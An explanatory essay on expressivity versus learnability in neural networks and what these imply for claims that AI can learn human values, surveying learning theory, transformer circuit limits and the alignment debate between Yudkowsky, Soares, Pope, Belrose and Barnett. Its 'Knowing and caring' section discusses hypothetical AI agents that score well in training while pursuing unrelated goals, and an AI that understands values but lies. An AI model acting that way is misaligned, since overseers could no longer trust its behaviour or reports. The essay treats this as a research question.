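# Expressivity and learnability in arguments about whether AI can learn human values

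## What a network can represent and what training can find

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets the weights by comparing the function's outputs with examples of the outputs people want. Expressivity is the range of functions a network can compute with different weights. Learnability is whether a particular training method, given a feasible number of examples and amount of computing, arrives at weights that compute the wanted function or something close to it. A network may be able to represent a function that no practical amount of training will find.

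Arguments about whether AI can learn human values often confuse what a network can represent with what training can find. An optimist may reason that a large enough network will learn moral judgment because networks can approximate practically any function and moral judgment is a function from situations to verdicts. This assumes that if suitable weights exist, training will find them. A pessimist may conclude that human values are out of reach because a theorem shows that training cannot find certain functions. This assumes that moral judgment resembles the functions in the theorem.

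### How training sets the weights

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) divides a deep learning system into four parts: an architecture, a dataset, an objective and a learning rule. The architecture is a function f(x; θ), where x is the input and θ is the full set of weights. In a basic network, the input passes through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming numbers by weights, adds up the results along with an offset, and applies a fixed nonlinear function to each sum, such as one that turns every negative number into zero. Without the nonlinear function, all the layers together could compute only what a single layer of weighted sums can. Large language models have more elaborate layers and far more weights, with trillions in the largest models according to *Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren and colleagues, 2026).

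The dataset pairs inputs with correct outputs. The objective, or loss, is a single number L(θ) that measures how far the network's outputs lie from the correct ones. Gradient descent, the standard learning rule, repeats one small correction many times:

θ(next) = θ(now) − η ∇L(θ(now))

The gradient ∇L gives the rate at which the loss rises as each weight increases. Subtracting a small multiple of the gradient, set by the learning rate η, moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. For example, suppose a network with one weight w outputs w times its input, and its only training example has input 2 and correct output 6. If the loss is half the squared error and w starts at 1, the output is 2, the error is 4 and the slope of the loss is −8. With a learning rate of 0.1, w moves to 1.8, then 2.28, and continues toward 3, where the error is zero.

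This can hardly go wrong with one weight, but with billions the loss is a surface in billions of dimensions, which can have long flat stretches and hollows that are not the lowest point. Each correction depends only on the slope at the current position, so a much better setting elsewhere has no influence on it. The result can also depend on the starting weights, which are usually random.

### Weights that exist and weights that training reaches

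An architecture's hypothesis class is the set of all functions it can compute with its allowed weights. A proof of expressivity shows that the target function, meaning the input-to-output rule the learner is supposed to acquire, is in this class or close to it. Universal approximation theorems show this for a very wide range of targets. Such proofs do not involve training. As *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (Kövér, Butoi and colleagues, 2026) points out, suitable weights may exist and training may still not reach them.

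In *Mind The Gap*, Saldyt and Kambhampati (2025) compared weights translated directly from textbook algorithms with weights produced by ordinary training. They used graph neural networks, which pass information along the links between points in a graph. With the translated weights, a network ran the algorithm exactly without any training. Such weights can easily represent algorithms that proceed one step after another, but these algorithms were harder to learn by training. Networks learned breadth-first search, which explores a graph level by level and can handle many points at once, more readily than depth-first search, which follows one path to its end before backing up. The difference remained after the researchers ruled out the length and complexity of the worked examples as causes. They suggest, in what they call a preliminary explanation, that gradient descent does best on shallow algorithms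 with many parallel operations.

*Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) examines seven theories about which tasks are easy or hard for transformers, the architecture behind current language models. Six of the theories concern expressivity and one concerns learnability. The study checked their predictions against small transformers and large pretrained models, and predictions that a task is hard held up much better than predictions that it is easy. The "easy" predictions tend to rest on handcrafted weights, which training is not guaranteed to find. But some of the "hard" predictions failed too. Three of the theories assume that each part of a transformer can attend to only one position in the input at a time, which implies that deciding whether a string of bits contains more ones than zeros should be hard. Transformers learned to do it, even on strings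 longer than those in training. An impossibility result about a simplified network applies to a real one only if the simplification leaves out nothing that matters to the task.

There is no general account yet of which of the functions a network can represent can also be found by training. Even for formal languages, which are sets of strings with exact membership rules, the question of which ones transformers can learn by gradient descent "remains wide open", according to *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs* (2026).

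### A judge and twenty features

In an invented example, a judge decides whether acts are permissible. Twenty yes/no features completely describe each act, such as whether it harms someone, whether that person consented, and whether it breaks a promise. The features allow 2^20 = 1,048,576 different cases. A rule classifies each case as permitted or forbidden, so there are 2^1,048,576 possible rules, a number with 315,653 digits. The target function is the judge's own rule, which is one of these.

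Storing a rule at one bit per case takes only 128 kilobytes, which is tiny compared with a modern language model. Identifying the right rule is harder. Suppose the judge has ruled on half of the cases. Then 2^524,288 rules agree with every ruling so far, and for any undecided case, exactly half of them permit the act and half forbid it. Without a further assumption, half a million rulings therefore give no information about the next case. This is a small example of the no-free-lunch theorem, which rules out any single learning strategy that generalizes on completely arbitrary data. Simon and colleagues infer from the theorem that deep learning must rely on features shared by the datasets on which it succeeds.

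The judge is a simplified example, because real moral cases do not come as lists of features. Someone has to notice what matters first, and Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that current approaches offer no general method for that step. The step can affect results a good deal. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) asked human raters to compare the moral reasoning of six language models from 2024 and early 2025 with that of ordinary people. No model did worse than the people on 12 published vignettes, where the relevant facts already stood out. But several models were significantly worse than the people at picking out the relevant facts in new scenarios that buried them in irrelevant detail.

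People's own rules are also less tidy than the judge's. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the public about who should receive a donated kidney. Ten applied thresholds to a patient's features or weighed those features in some other nonlinear way, six were unsure of their judgments, and four changed their opinions during the conversation.

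So the toy example makes learning easier than it is in reality, because the learner is given the features and the judge never changes their mind. It also makes learning harder in one way, because it allows rules with no pattern, and nobody's morality is a list of a million unrelated verdicts. A difficulty in the toy example is only a reason to look for the same difficulty in real moral judgment.

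### Three obstacles

Learning theory has a standard way of dividing up the ways a trained network can go wrong. Jiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Analysis of Deep Learning*, give it as an inequality:

expected excess error ≤ approximation error + 2 × statistical error + optimization error

The left side is the trained network's error on the whole population of cases, minus the error of the best possible predictor. Approximation error is the part of this excess that even the best function in the hypothesis class cannot avoid. Statistical error is the largest gap between sample error and population error for any function in the class. Optimization error is how much worse the trained network fits the sample than the best-fitting function in the class does. The bound guarantees success only when all three are small, and many analyses get their guarantee by assuming that the optimization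 error is zero. A large approximation error guarantees failure, because the trained network belongs to the hypothesis class and cannot do better than the best function in it. A large statistical or optimization error does not by itself show that the network failed, because the right side is only an upper limit and the real error may be far below it.

The formula leaves out one obstacle. All its terms refer to the population that the data come from, and that population may not determine the target. Suppose that in every case the judge publishes, harm occurs exactly when the affected person did not consent. "Forbid what harms" and "forbid what lacks consent" then give the same verdict every time. They disagree about a boxing match, in which one fighter harms another who agreed to it, but more published cases of the same sort will never reveal the difference. The target is therefore not identifiable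 from these data, meaning that even an unlimited amount of them would not single out one answer.

In other situations the data would eventually determine the answer, but only after too many examples. If the judge's verdicts follow no pattern, a learner needs a ruling on every case. At one ruling a minute, eight hours a day and 250 days a year, that would take the judge almost nine years, or about 9,000 years with thirty features instead of twenty. But if a single feature decides everything, there are only 40 candidate rules, and a few varied cases will usually eliminate all but one. The number of examples a learner needs to reach a stated accuracy with a stated confidence is its sample complexity, which depends heavily on how many candidate rules it has to choose from.

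The remaining obstacle is that gradient descent may take impossibly long to find weights that reproduce the right answer, even when there are enough examples to determine it. This is provably true of some targets. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2026) starts from the fact that neural networks can express functions that gradient descent cannot learn in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of inputs. The usual example is parity, whose answer depends on whether the number of "yes" entries among certain inputs is odd or even. Yet networks learn most practical tasks well, so Furman and colleagues conclude that practical targets must have some property that the hardest ones lack. Nobody has fully identified that property, so the hardness theorem alone doesn't show whether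 moral judgment has it.

### Which fitting function training picks

If training finds weights that fit every example, that alone is little evidence that the network will be accurate on other cases. Kawaguchi and Huang (2019), in *Gradient Descent Finds Global Minima for Generalizable Deep Neural Networks*, proved that gradient descent can fit any dataset, given a suitable network whose number of weights grows roughly in proportion to the number of examples. They also trained an 18-layer network on 50,000 images of noise with randomly chosen labels, and it reached 100 percent accuracy. Because the labels were random, there was no rule for the network to learn and apply to new images. People want a model of human values to generalize, which means being accurate on cases outside the training set.

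Inductive bias is a learner's tendency to pick some functions over others that fit the data equally well. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, illustrates it with points that lie on a straight line. A polynomial with many terms can pass through all of them in infinitely many ways, most of which swing widely between the points. One remedy is to remove the higher powers, which shrinks the hypothesis class. Wilson prefers to keep them and add a penalty that grows with the power, so that the curve stays straight unless it must bend to fit the data. In Wilson's comparison on three problems, a 15th-order polynomial with this penalty did as well as or better than polynomials of order 2 and order 15 without the penalty, regardless of the amount of data.

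A neural network can have such preferences without anyone having written them down. In *From Approximation to Emergence*, Zhao (2026) asks both why gradient methods find useful solutions and what preference the algorithm imposes in finding them. Part of the preference is present before training begins. Kövér and colleagues proved that a transformer with random starting weights almost surely computes a function that, for at least some inputs, barely responds to a change in any single entry. In their experiments, this bias toward low sensitivity persisted after training.

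Both the harm rule and the consent rule fit all the published cases, so inductive bias determines whether the judge's apprentice forbids the boxing match under the first or permits it under the second. If that bias happens to favor the judge's rule, the apprentice generalizes correctly even though the cases don't show which rule that is. Optimism about AI learning human values can rest on such agreement, whether by luck or design, but it then needs evidence about which rules training favors.

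### The order of the checks

A claim that a model can learn human values has to pass all of the following checks. One failed check is enough to show that a model cannot learn them, but the failure has to concern human values and not just some function that the same network could represent. Any check can fail even if all the others pass.

1. Fix the target. A network may reproduce the judge's rulings without a single mistake when the claim was about the rulings the judge would give after longer thought.

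2. Check that the network can represent it. Suppose the judge forbids helping exactly one of two people with equal claims. A network that only adds up weighted features and compares the total with a cutoff cannot express that rule, and extra data or time will not help.

3. Check that the data settle the answer. If no published case involves an animal, the judge's view of animals stays open however long the record grows.

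4. Count the examples. A single exception that depends on all 20 features at once has about a 1 percent chance of turning up among 10,000 cases picked at random.

5. Check that training can find the answer in reasonable time. All 1,048,576 rulings may be on file, and gradient descent may still stall far from any weights that reproduce them.

6. Find out which answers training prefers. A learner that is right on 99.9 percent of the cases still gets about a thousand wrong, and its inductive bias helps determine whether those are trivial cases or the gravest ones.

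7. Test the trained model. If harm and lack of consent coincide in the test cases as they did in training, a network with the wrong rule gets a perfect score.

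## Stating exactly what is to be learned

The claim that AI can learn human values is hard to check because "learn", "can" and "human values" each have more than one meaning. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most do not define values and rely on "preferences" instead. In practice a preference is often a choice between two options, such as two chatbot answers. Someone may choose one answer for a moral reason or just because it is shorter.

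### Predicting, inferring and acting

A system that has learned human values may be able to predict what people do or judge, infer what they value, or act on those values itself. Each ability has a different target function, and success at one does not show that the system has the next.

For prediction, the function to be learned maps a situation to a person's response. If the judge in the earlier example rules more harshly when tired, a good predictor forecasts a harsher ruling late in the day.

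Inferring the judge's values means learning a function V that scores outcomes by how much the judge values them. If the judge regrets the tired rulings, V should not reflect them. But the rulings alone don't show how much of the harshness came from tiredness, so the learner has to assume something about how the judge's values lead to rulings. Predicting the rulings doesn't require this assumption. In 2020, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth gave the extreme case of simulating every molecule in a group of people. The simulation would predict everything they do and would contain their values somewhere, but someone would still have to find them.

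For action, the target is a policy, which maps situations to the system's own actions. A policy acts on V if it chooses actions whose outcomes V scores highly, including when nobody is checking. A system can predict what people value without acting on it, just as con artists often know exactly what their victims care about and use that knowledge to rob them. So a model's moral verdicts matching people's is evidence about prediction. To get evidence about action, testers have to give the system a task and watch what it does. Good behavior does not prove good understanding either, since a hospital robot that calls a nurse whenever it is unsure can behave well with a very poor model of what patients value.

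### Two meanings of "can"

Write f* for the target function and, as before, f(x; θ) for the network. The expressivity claim is:

there are weights θ for which f(x; θ) = f*(x) in every situation x

A close approximation is usually enough. The learnability claim concerns a training method that receives m examples, takes t steps and returns a network:

Pr[ error of the returned network ≤ ε ] ≥ 1 − δ

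The network's error is the share of new cases, from the same source as the examples, on which its answer differs from f*. The tolerated error is ε, and δ is the tolerated chance that a training run produces a network with a larger error, for instance because the examples happened to be unrepresentative. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, a training run must have at least a 99 percent chance of producing a network that is right on at least 95 percent of new cases.

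The expressivity claim does not involve a training method, m or t. A network that can store a separate verdict for each of the judge's cases can represent every possible rule. But if the rule has no pattern, training on 10,000 rulings provides no information about the other cases, and the network will get about 49.5 percent of all cases wrong on average.

The optimist's argument from universal approximation uses "can" in two senses. The premise that a large network can compute moral judgment means that suitable weights exist, but the conclusion that the network can learn moral judgment means that training will find them. To support that conclusion, the argument needs a further premise about a particular training method and how many examples and steps it needs.

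In *Supplement to “Why AI alignment could be hard”* (2021), the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra argues for such a premise separately. Cotra describes machine learning as a search over programs. By the universal approximation theorem, some network would produce insightful policy analysis, but Cotra notes that it might need a computer the size of Saturn, or that a smaller one might exist and gradient descent might have almost no chance of finding it. Cotra still thought it plausible that training could succeed. Cotra estimated that a network about as powerful as the human brain would be roughly 100 to 10,000 times larger than the largest network of 2021, and that training it might become affordable in 15 to 30 years. The estimate is disputable, but it does concern training. It covers only capability and leaves open what a capable network would value.

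### Values as a natural concept

Wentworth's argument for optimism starts from the observation that networks trained only to predict their data often end up with a single neuron, or a simple pattern of activity, that responds to trees. Wentworth's explanation is that "tree" is a natural abstraction, meaning a concept that keeps only the information about a thing that matters far away from it. The exact position of each molecule in a trunk makes no noticeable difference across a field, so it is more efficient for a predictor to track the tree instead. "Human" should be a natural abstraction for the same reason, and values are part of the useful information about humans, much as branching patterns are for trees. Wentworth gave about a 70 percent chance that a broad class of predictive systems would end up with a simple internal representation of human values.

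To get a system that acts on the values rather than only inferring them, developers would then train it on data about what people want, while giving it access to the representation. These data are an imperfect proxy, since people make mistakes when they give feedback. Wentworth hopes the system will use the ready-made representation of values and never learn to model the feedback process, including its mistakes. The data would have to be good enough to steer the system toward human values but noisy enough to hide how the feedback process works, and Wentworth allows that no data may meet both conditions. Even if the representation exists, Wentworth gave this step only a 10 to 20 percent chance. Wentworth put the chance of the whole path working at about 10 percent, so the 70 percent figure is not a forecast of well-behaved AI.

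### How complex values are

Much of the pessimism about values goes back to a story in Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007). Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI. In the story, a machine brings about any outcome its user can specify. The user's mother is trapped in a burning building, so the user asks for her to be as far as possible from the building's center. The gas main explodes and hurls her body into the air. If the user forbids explosions, she falls from a window and breaks her neck. Each correction leaves other terrible outcomes open, because the user also cares about her health, her state of mind, the family dog and much else. Yudkowsky concludes that no wish is safe unless it includes an entire human morality.

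This relies on Kolmogorov complexity, which here is the length of the shortest program that would reproduce every judgment a person would make. In the judge example, specifying one of the 40 single-feature rules takes about 5 bits, while specifying a rule with no pattern takes over a million, one for each case. Yudkowsky holds that the figure for a human being is finite but not small.

Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose, two AI researchers, seem to reach the opposite view in a 2023 essay arguing that AI is easy to control. *Some quick thoughts on “AI is easy to control”* (2023), a critical reply, quotes their reasoning. They argue that a society's values cannot be very complex, because almost everyone in it shares and understands them. Science can become too complex for any one person to understand because people divide the labor, but children have to learn values within a few years. Pope and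 Belrose expect an AI to learn morality early too, and to want to stay moral as it becomes more powerful.

The two sides disagree less about complexity than they seem to. The critical reply includes a guess that human values could be described in less than a gigabyte, and it accepts that an AI could learn them. A gigabyte is small compared with a model that has trillions of weights, but far too much for a person to write out as a wish. Whether the values count as simple therefore depends on who has to supply the information, and Pope and Belrose expect the learning system to supply most of it.

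A system can learn much of what it needs, but the small part that people specify can still determine what the learned part is for. The chess program AlphaZero got a reward of 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, and from this it developed very complicated judgments about which positions are good. If its developers had reversed the signs, the same learning process would have produced a player that tries to lose.

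Human children also start with drives that evolution has shaped. The critical reply imagines an alien child who is instead born associating goodness with sorting pebbles. Rewards could teach this child a human language without removing the wish to sort pebbles. The quick learning of human children therefore shows that a human brain needs few examples, but gradient descent on a neural network may need more, or may settle on something else. Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope and Belrose*, guesses that the drives behind compassion would fit in hundreds of lines of informal code, but sees little comfort in this because nobody knows what those lines are. Byrnes argues that training on human ratings does not supply them either, because ratings reflect the preferences of adults. Those preferences differ from innate drives as an adult's sense of humor differs from the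 hormones and brain signals behind laughter. An optimist can still argue directly that ratings capture adult preferences well, and Byrnes says this might be right.

### A value function that answers questions

Matthew Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) distinguishes an AI's understanding of human values from an explicit function that people can consult about how good an outcome is. An AI might understand values but lie or stay silent, so that nobody could use its understanding. MIRI called the search for an explicit function of this kind the value identification problem. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, generally gave reasonable answers to ethical questions and did what its users meant. Barnett therefore expected that people would soon be able to ask a successor about any outcome and use its answers as a "human value function" about as good as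 a person's judgment.

Barnett also argued that MIRI had expected this to be hard. In a 2017 talk, Nate Soares of MIRI compared future AI to the enchanted broom in *Fantasia*, which floods the room after Mickey Mouse orders it to fill a cauldron. Barnett thought near-future AI would not make mistakes like that.

Barnett offers informal evidence about inference, as the term is used here, over the range of outcomes that people ordinarily describe in text, with no measured error rate. Barnett explicitly does not claim that GPT-4 cares about human values. One commenter replied that calling a random phone number and asking a stranger what is good would also give human-level moral judgment, but would not make a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) any safer. Another answered that a stranger would be slow and lack context, whereas developers could build a language model into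 the AI's own decision-making.

### Knowing and caring

Yudkowsky replied to Barnett that getting something into an AI's preferences is different from getting it into the AI's predictive model. Yudkowsky had always expected a superintelligence to predict human approval easily, and in 2024 he added a note to the story about the wish, saying that it concerns what an AI would have to want. Soares (2023) made the same objection to Pope and Belrose in *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”*, arguing that an AI will of course be able to work out what people want, but by default it will not care.

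Soares's example is human evolution, in which natural selection favored whatever spread our genes. People now understand this and use birth control anyway, because they were never motivated by spreading genes. Pope answered that evolution and gradient descent work too differently for us to predict one from the other. That is a fair objection to using evolution as a forecast, but the example still shows that a mind can understand what its training process selected for and not pursue it.

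An AI could end up this way because training selects for high scores. Cotra lists kinds of data that might be used to train a very capable system: records of what people did, ratings of what people approve of, and measurements of what worked. All of these score what a model does. The critical reply to Pope and Belrose points out that an agent with an unrelated goal would also score well if it understood that high scores served its goal. Gradient descent would then make it better at scoring well but might leave its goal unchanged. A better understanding of human values could even help such an agent. The possibility of such agents does not make them likely, and whether training tends to produce them is a question about inductive bias.

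Pope replied to Soares that the original argument had always been about more than knowledge. Pope wrote that human values are easy to "learn / internalize / hook up to decision making", so an AI would be aligned before it was capable enough to destroy civilization. This is a claim about how an AI would act, but the argument from children and shared culture is mainly evidence that values are easy to understand. The further claim that they are easy to internalize needs separate support.

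If a model already knows human values, training can aim at them somewhat more easily, since turning a concept the model has into a goal takes very little extra information. But as another commenter on Barnett's essay pointed out, a better model of the world also makes every other goal easier to specify. Whether training aims at human values therefore depends on how simple they are compared with the rival goals that would do equally well in training.

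The distinction between knowing and caring is also a problem for pessimists. One commenter asked how anyone knows that GPT-4 merely predicts human preferences and does not hold them, and what observation would tell the two apart. Another participant, Vojta Kovarik, was willing to say that current language models do care about people's preferences, but questioned whether powerful AIs would do so robustly, meaning without also caring about other things, in new kinds of situations, and under much stronger pressure to optimize. This version of the worry is more testable, because researchers can look for such failures without first settling whether a network really cares about anything.

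### What a claim has to state

Anyone who claims that AI can learn human values has to specify the target first. Besides choosing between predicting, inferring and acting, they should say whether "values" means what people would say now or what they would say if they knew more and had thought longer. Yudkowsky calls an ideal of the second kind coherent extrapolated volition. Barnett meant the judgments of ordinary people, and asking a language model about those is much easier than working out what humanity would want on reflection. A claim about safety may need a different target. In the same discussion, Yudkowsky said that the concepts worth getting a superintelligence to value are ones such as low impact, which are not ordinary human values.

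A claim about whether AI can learn human values also has to specify whose values are meant. If 60 percent of people would permit an act and 40 percent would forbid it, a model that always gives the majority's verdict is wrong about the views of the other 40 percent.

The range of situations considered can greatly change the result. *Evaluating LLM Responses to Moral Scenarios* (Shi and Scherrer, 2024) found that language models tended to agree with human judgment in clear cases. In ambiguous cases, most models were uncertain, while a few large commercial ones shared definite preferences. A test made up mostly of clear cases would therefore show high agreement but provide little information about ambiguous ones. For a claim about action, the description of the range must also specify how much power the system has.

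How much error we can tolerate depends on how people will use the model. Suppose a model judges 9,990 out of 10,000 plans correctly and wildly overrates the other ten. If people use it to judge plans picked at random, it will be wrong about one time in a thousand. But if a planner picks the highest-rated of all 10,000, it will pick one of the ten overrated plans. Carlsmith discusses a related question, how closely an AI's motives must match ours, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, which critiques a central argument in a book by Yudkowsky and Soares.

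Finally, the training method has to be part of the claim. Byrnes thinks that many of Pope and Belrose's arguments hold only for systems trained like today's language models, which first learn to predict human text and then learn from human ratings. Byrnes expects powerful AI to learn more like brains do, by continual trial and error, and wants Pope and Belrose to say that their essay does not cover this case. Belrose denies that the arguments depend on language models and thinks they hold for almost any system whose internal connections developers can adjust directly.

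A testable version of the claim might read: "After training by gradient descent on 20,000 verdicts from randomly chosen Canadian adults about everyday conflicts at work, this pretrained language model will, with 99 percent probability, predict the majority's verdict on at least 95 percent of new conflicts of the same kind." The claim is false if repeated training runs reach only 80 percent.

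## Checking that a network can represent the target

Once it is clear which target function a claim is about, the next step is to check whether any setting of the network's weights would compute it. Optimists usually answer by citing the universal approximation theorem, which is true but weaker than its name suggests.

### The universal approximation theorem

The theorem concerns networks with one hidden layer, meaning a single layer of units between input and output. Such a network takes d numbers, x = (x₁, …, x_d), and computes

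F(x) = a₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + … + a_mσ(w_m·x + b_m)

Each of the m hidden units forms a weighted sum of the inputs, adds an offset b and applies a fixed continuous function σ. The output is a weighted sum of the results. Mukherjee and Talukdar (2026), in *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks*, trace the theorem from George Cybenko's 1989 proof for S-shaped σ to the exact condition on σ, which other mathematicians found in 1993:

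if σ is not a polynomial, then for every continuous function f on a bounded domain and every ε > 0, some m and some weights give |F(x) − f(x)| ≤ ε at every x in the domain

The domain might be all points whose coordinates lie between 0 and 1, and the network may do anything outside it. "Continuous" means that f makes no sudden jumps, but a yes/no verdict based on a quantity that can vary gradually, such as how much someone stole, jumps at the cutoff. Cybenko's result for such verdicts therefore allows the network to be wrong on a small part of the domain.

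Like other expressivity results, the theorem does not cover data or training. It also gives no value for m, as *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out. *Formal Analysis of the Sigmoid Function* (2025), which contains a computer-checked proof of the theorem, notes that a constructive proof does give a sufficient number of units, though fewer might be enough.

### Building a function from steps

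The idea behind the theorem can be shown with one input. Suppose f is defined between 0 and 1 and never changes faster than C per unit of input. This interval is divided into m equal pieces, with m at least C/ε, and each piece is given a unit that outputs 0 below a threshold and 1 from the threshold on. The first unit sets the starting height. Each later unit switches on at the start of its piece and adds the change in f since the start of the previous piece. The sum is a staircase that equals f at the start of every piece and differs from it by at most C/m, which is no more than ε. If C is 2 and ε is 0.01, 200 units are enough. S-shaped units with very large weights are almost steps, so they can be used instead.

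With more inputs, a similar proof divides the domain into small cells and builds a bump over each one, scaled to the height of f there. The number of cells becomes a problem, because d inputs and cells of width δ require about (1/δ)^d of them. With 20 inputs and cells 0.1 wide, that is 10^20 cells.

### Counting units for the judge's rule

The judge's 20 features are all yes or no, so every case is an isolated point and a network can match any rule exactly. Beshkov (2026), in *Constructive Bounds for the Topological Expressivity of Neural Networks*, uses a bump that equals 1 at its center and falls to 0 at distance 1. With yes/no inputs, a single unit produces it:

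max(0, 1 − number of features on which x differs from the stored case)

The unit outputs 1 for the stored case and 0 for every other. Using one such unit for each forbidden case and adding up their outputs gives a lookup table with up to 1,048,576 units. *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019) shows that storing only the rarer verdict halves the maximum to 524,288. A table of that size contains about 11 million numbers, because each unit has 20 weights and an offset.

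Better designs save only a little for a typical rule. Kratsios, Zvigelsky and Hart (2025), in *Quantifying The Limits of AI Reasoning*, show that a rule with B yes/no inputs needs at most on the order of 2^B weights, and that this is nearly optimal for a rule without special structure. If all the weights together take up fewer than 1,048,576 bits, the network has fewer possible settings than there are rules, so it can't represent them all. The number of units alone can therefore be misleading. *Arbitrary-Accuracy Neural Approximation with Optimal Neuron Count and Optimal Bit Complexity* (2026) achieves any desired accuracy from d + 1 hidden units, or 21 for the judge, with a specially designed discontinuous σ, but the information then has to be stored in the digits of the weights.

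At the other extreme, suppose the judge adds 3 points for harm and 2 for a broken promise, subtracts 4 for consent, and forbids anything with a total above zero. A single unit can compute this rule. Bounds on such rules, including one in *Boolean threshold functions, neuron capacity, and memory retrieval* (2026), put the number a single unit can express on 20 features between 2^132 and 2^400, a tiny fraction of the 2^1,048,576 possible rules.

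A network with no hidden units cannot represent a rule that forbids helping exactly one of two people with equal claims. Let p and q be the weights for helping each person and b the offset, with a positive total meaning "forbidden". Forbidding help to one person alone requires p + b > 0 and q + b > 0, so p + q + 2b > 0. Permitting the other two options, helping neither and helping both, requires b ≤ 0 and p + q + b ≤ 0, so p + q + 2b ≤ 0. No weights satisfy both conditions. Adding two hidden units makes the rule representable. One switches on if at least one person is helped, the other switches on if both are, and the output subtracts the second from the first.

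A network can need far fewer units if they are arranged in many layers instead of one. Mukherjee and Talukdar describe a construction by Matus Telgarsky that starts with a "tent", a function that rises from 0 to 1 and falls back again, which three units can compute. Feeding the output into another tent doubles the number of peaks, so ten tents in a row make 512 peaks with about 30 units. In a network with one hidden layer, each unit of the common kind that turns negative numbers into zero adds at most one bend, so the network would need more than a thousand units to make the same peaks.

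Knowing that some network can represent the judge's rule tells us almost nothing about the rule, since some network can also represent a million random verdicts. The claim becomes informative when it includes the network's size. Kratsios and colleagues proved that a network can copy a circuit of elementary operations piece by piece, with about as many units as the circuit has operations. If the judge's rule fits in a statute with 60 uses of "and", "or" and "not", a network with very roughly 60 units can represent it. In *A Theory of Deep Learning Must Include Compositional Sparsity*, Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2025) conclude more broadly that a deep network of polynomial size can approximate whatever a computer can work out in polynomial time. Networks with one hidden layer may need exponential size for the same functions.

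### What a transformer can compute in one pass

A transformer reads a text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In each layer, a mechanism called attention lets every position take in a weighted average of information from other positions. The number of layers is fixed, so a model that answers immediately performs the same number of sequential steps for a 100-page contract as for a single sentence.

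Theorists compare what a transformer can compute with what circuits can compute. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers and a polynomial number of "and", "or", "not" and majority gates, with no limit on the number of inputs per gate. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys proofs that a transformer with a fixed number of layers, answering in one pass, can solve only problems in TC⁰ if it stores its numbers with about log n bits of precision for an input of length n. The proofs replace each part of a layer with a small circuit, using majority gates for the averaging. Because the number of layers is fixed, the circuit's depth is too. If the precision does not grow with n, the limit drops to AC⁰, which is TC⁰ without majority gates.

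These are upper limits, and a real transformer might fall well short of them. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (Svete, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) shows exactly what transformers can compute when the input is followed by a polynomial number of blank symbols, which give them room for parallel work. They compute exactly AC⁰ with constant precision and exactly TC⁰ with growing precision. Widening them or changing the type of attention makes no difference, but running the same layers repeatedly adds power.

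It is an open question whether TC⁰ leaves out anything a computer can do in polynomial time. Most experts believe it does, particularly for problems in which each step depends on the last. There are direct proofs of limits on transformers with few layers. *On the Computational Hardness of Transformers* (Saha, Ye and colleagues, 2026) cites one showing that these transformers cannot compose functions unless their width grows polynomially with the input. Composing functions is like reading a contract in which clause 4 defers to clause 19, which defers to clause 7.

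All of these results concern inputs that grow without limit. For inputs up to any fixed length, a large enough transformer can represent any rule, if necessary by storing the answer for each input in a table.

### What written steps add

Most current language models can write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The model adds each new token to its input and runs again, so it can use earlier results and is no longer limited to a fixed number of stages. How much computing power this adds depends on how many steps the model may write for an input of length n. Kolaitis and Sengupta collect results showing that a model that writes about log n steps stays inside TC⁰, while one that writes a number of steps proportional to n can do any computation that takes linear time. With polynomially many steps, the model can solve exactly the problems solvable in polynomial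 time.

In the proofs, the transformer simulates a Turing machine, an idealized computer that follows fixed rules and writes on an endless tape. The transformer has no tape, so its tokens record what the machine did at every step. To find the symbol under the machine's head, the transformer adds up all past movements to get the current position, finds the last time the head was there, and reads what the machine wrote then.

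*A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran, 2026) proves that longer chains of thought let transformers solve more problems. For any reasonable r(n) of at least n and any ε > 0, transformers that write about r(n)^(1+ε) steps can solve problems that no transformer can solve with about r(n). For example, some problems can be solved with about n^2.01 steps but not with about n^2. No fixed polynomial number of steps is therefore enough for every problem solvable in polynomial time.

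Experiments are loosely consistent with this. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) cites a 2021 study in which a model with 6 billion weights solved 20.6 percent of school math problems when trained to write out its steps and 5.2 percent when trained to answer directly. The paper's own tests found no benefit from written steps on tasks inside TC⁰. But these are trained models, so a low score may reflect their training rather than a limit on expressivity. Written steps can also make a function easier to learn, which is separate from whether the network can represent it.

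### "Turing complete" models

A system is Turing complete if it can compute anything a Turing machine can. Many papers prove this for transformers, and *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to the kind of attention real models use. Cui, Wei and He (2026) object in *The Turing-Completeness of Autoregressive Transformers Relies Heavily on Context Management* that most such proofs let the model's context window (the text it can read at once) or its numerical precision grow with the task. Real models have a fixed window and fixed precision, so these proofs describe a family of ever larger models.

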